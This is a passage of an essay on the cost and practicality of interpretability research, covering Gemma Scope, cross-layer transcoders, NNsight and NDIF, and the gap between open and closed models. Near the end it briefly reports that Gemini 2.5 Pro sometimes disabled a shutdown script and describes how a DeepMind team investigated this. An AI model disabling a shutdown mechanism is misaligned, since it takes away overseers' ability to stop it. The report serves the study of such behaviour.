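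Storage was another difficulty. Activations for 8 billion tokens from one location in the 9-billion-parameter model fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues kept them on disk because storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as rerunning the model. They put the project's total compute at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Google DeepMind (2024) put it at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute. The two figures are consistent if training Gemma 2 9B took about a third more compute than training GPT-3.

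In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a larger set of tools for the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The set includes cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. These take a lot of computation for deep models, since a model with 10 layers has 55 such pairs of layers and one with 40 has 820. In the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe code that makes the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, though the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

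Anthropic used the same kind of transcoder on a much more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used to study addition in that model and estimates the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two Gemma 2 models. The table compares the main figures.

| Work | What researchers train | Compute | Activations stored |
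|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | One network | About 2 × 10¹⁴ operations | – |
| Loading a toy language model | Nothing | Negligible | – |
| Gemma Scope | Over 2,000 autoencoders; over 400 in the main release, with more than 30 million latents | Over 20% of GPT-3's training | About 20 pebibytes |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Autoencoders and transcoders with over 1 trillion parameters in total | – | About 110 petabytes |
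| Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma 2 2B (estimate) | 2 million latents, 1 billion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or 210 H100-hours | – |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma 2 9B (estimate) | 5 million latents, 3 billion tokens | 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 3,844 H100-hours | – |
| Largest cross-layer transcoder, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million latents, about 16 billion tokens | – | – |

For a given model, the compute grows with the number of latents times the number of tokens. A transcoder for Gemma 2 9B as large as Haiku's, trained for as long, would therefore take about 32 times the estimate in the table, or roughly 120,000 H100-hours. The compute for Haiku itself would differ, and Anthropic has not published that model's size.

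After that, tracing a single prompt takes little compute but still a lot of human work, because even a pruned graph often contains hundreds of latents and tens of thousands of connections. Default pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior that the full graph explains.

### One network or many

When training takes little compute, researchers can repeat an experiment on new networks, which affects how general their claims can be. If a fraction q of all training runs would produce some mechanism, the chance that n independent runs all produce it is qⁿ. Researchers who find the mechanism in 30 networks out of 30 can be fairly confident that q is at least 0.90, because a lower value would give that result less than 5% of the time. If they find it in the only network they have, the same reasoning rules out only values below 0.05.

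The 30 small networks all learned to track whether the number of ones was odd or even, but the number of neurons needed to carry the answer varied between them. A researcher who studied only one of these networks could have reported that all such networks need the same number.

Researchers can lack the hardware to repeat training runs even on models much smaller than production models. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained GPT-2 small on ordinary English and on two altered versions that no human language resembles. They report limited hardware, and they trained the model once per condition on each of two datasets. The model did much worse when every sentence was reversed. When the position of a negation depended on the number of words, the result on one dataset was almost the same as for ordinary English. Wang and Ma caution that single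 runs do not permit formal statistical inference, so they cannot say whether such a small difference would persist with a new random seed.

Researchers can also train small networks that differ in only one design choice. Olsson and colleagues altered the keys that attention heads use, and Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, then compared the resulting networks. Researchers can edit a production model's activations or fine-tune it, but only its developer could repeat the original training with one thing changed, at roughly the original cost. Comparing Llama with Gemma is a poor substitute because they differ in data, architecture and training.

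Between these extremes are sets of models such as the Pythia models that Trott compared across nine seeds, but the largest of those had only 410 million parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained some of their autoencoders and transcoders with several random seeds. Comparing these can show whether a second autoencoder finds the same latents in the same Gemma model, but not whether a second Gemma, trained from a different starting point, would have learned the same features.

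Studying one model is enough for some purposes, such as Anthropic's check on its own evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a claim about how language models in general do addition needs evidence from more than one model, even if the first was tested on a thousand prompts.

### Forms of access

Companies that keep a model's weights closed usually sell access to its outputs, but not to the activations that interpretability researchers need. With open weights, researchers can inspect and change everything if they have the hardware. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes models of up to 70 billion parameters as feasible for groups with high-end chips. Larger models are much harder to study. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of chip memory just to hold its weights at 16-bit precision, and the researcher's code has to work across many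 machines.

NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) let researchers experiment on large open models without running the models themselves. NNsight is a free library that records what a researcher wants to do to a model, including which activations to read and which to overwrite. NDIF keeps the models running on its own computers, carries out the recorded steps as a model runs, and returns only the values the researcher asked for. Several researchers can share one copy of a model. In one example, three lines of code set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value, which makes the model complete a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". Adding a short instruction to the code sends the same experiment to NDIF.

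The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is based at Northeastern University and uses public computing resources, including a cluster called DeltaAI, according to the US National Science Foundation's *NAIRR at 2 years*. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, along with checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model taken during training.

None of this lets researchers study the internals of a closed model. But Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues intend their design as a standard for services that expose a model's internals, and a company could in principle use it without releasing the weights. If so, engineering is no longer the main obstacle, though a company might still refuse in order to protect its secrets.

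### Borrowing other people's tools

Researchers can also avoid most of the cost by using tools that someone else has trained. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with 26 pretrained autoencoders from Gemma Scope, one for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. The experiments took 250 chip-hours on four Nvidia A40 chips. Finding the circuits took about 10 of those hours, and almost all the rest went to causal tests, which steered groups of latents to measure their influence.

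Anthropic kept Haiku closed, but Ameisen and colleagues published their method, advice on training the transcoders and the code for viewing the graphs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used the method on the known mechanism by which GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another. The company considered the replication a success but saw hints that the transcoders may break the computation down differently. The website Neuronpedia offers circuit tracing for Gemma 3 with the transcoders from Gemma Scope 2.

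Researchers who use tools made by others depend on decisions they may not know about. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several released sets of autoencoders, including Qwen Scope, made for the Qwen models. Qwen Scope's makers had filtered out unusually large activations but hadn't specified the cutoff, so the testers had to try 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. With no filter, one autoencoder reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately than predicting their average every time. Someone who applied it to every token might blame the autoencoder, or the whole approach, for an error caused by preparing the activations differently from its makers.

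### How far open models trail closed ones

The argument that researchers outside the large companies have no choice but to study toy models is unconvincing, because open models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated from its index of general capability that open models trailed by an average of only four months between January and May 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

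Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in some abilities than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities, and a September estimate of about 7 months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly. Even so, an outsider can study a model that would have been near the frontier less than a year earlier. Closed weights therefore do not force researchers to study toy models, unless their question is about one particular closed model.

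Money and tools still limit which models researchers can study. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes, or the memory of 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and experiments would need more. Lower precision would reduce this. Gemma Scope 2 only covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, and the largest language model on NDIF's list dates from 2024. The open models that are easiest to interpret are therefore further behind the frontier than Epoch AI's figure of four months.

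### Cheap methods on an expensive model

Cost still matters when researchers have full access to a model. The DeepMind team that investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script worked for the company that owns the model, but still considered methods that use the model's internals expensive on a frontier model. It therefore began by reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt, and stopped once it had traced the behavior to confusion about the instructions.

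This was a sensible order of work for the team's question, which was whether apparently dangerous behavior had a harmless explanation. Changing the prompt gave causal evidence at a tiny fraction of the cost of training new transcoders. But it does not show how Gemini weighs conflicting instructions, and written reasoning can leave out part of what drives a model's answer. The team accepts that the simplest method depends on what is already available, and thinks circuit tracing should be a standard step when someone has already trained cross-layer transcoders for a model.

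The team also points out that simple methods suit researchers outside AI companies because these methods usually need less compute. An outsider with a limited budget can therefore prompt, probe or steer a capable open model instead of having to use a small one.

### Economy or convenience

The low cost of toy models is a strong reason to use them when a question requires many training runs or a known answer. They also let researchers find problems with an expensive tool before using 120,000 H100-hours on it. In a one-week project, researchers tested cross-layer transcoders on computations they already knew and found that the transcoders could learn features that skip some of the steps.

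However, studying a small network saves resources only if doing so can answer the research question. Casper's complaint that researchers choose tasks to suit their methods is partly about this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues provide some evidence of the pattern in a survey of 184 interpretability papers. Even after more capable open models became available, 60.6% of the papers since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

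They suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. Habit could also explain the figure. The starter notebook that Nanda recommended with his toy models was set up for GPT-2 small, and researchers can compare new results on that model with years of earlier ones. The survey cannot separate these causes, and it predates Gemma Scope 2 and Anthropic's circuit tracing. A newer survey would be more informative because researchers now have cheaper ways to study larger models.

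Convenience influences work on production models too. Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope partly because it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research. Researchers may now choose a Gemma model because autoencoders for it are already available, much as others chose GPT-2 small. Spending more does not guarantee a better choice of project either. The DeepMind team, which included several people who worked on Gemma Scope, later judged that it had learned too little from much of its 2024 research on sparse autoencoders because it had measured reconstruction error instead of success on useful tasks.

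As access to large open models improves, researchers who use GPT-2 small only because nothing larger fits on their chip should be ready to switch, but those who train small networks because a claim needs 30 random seeds will still need small networks.
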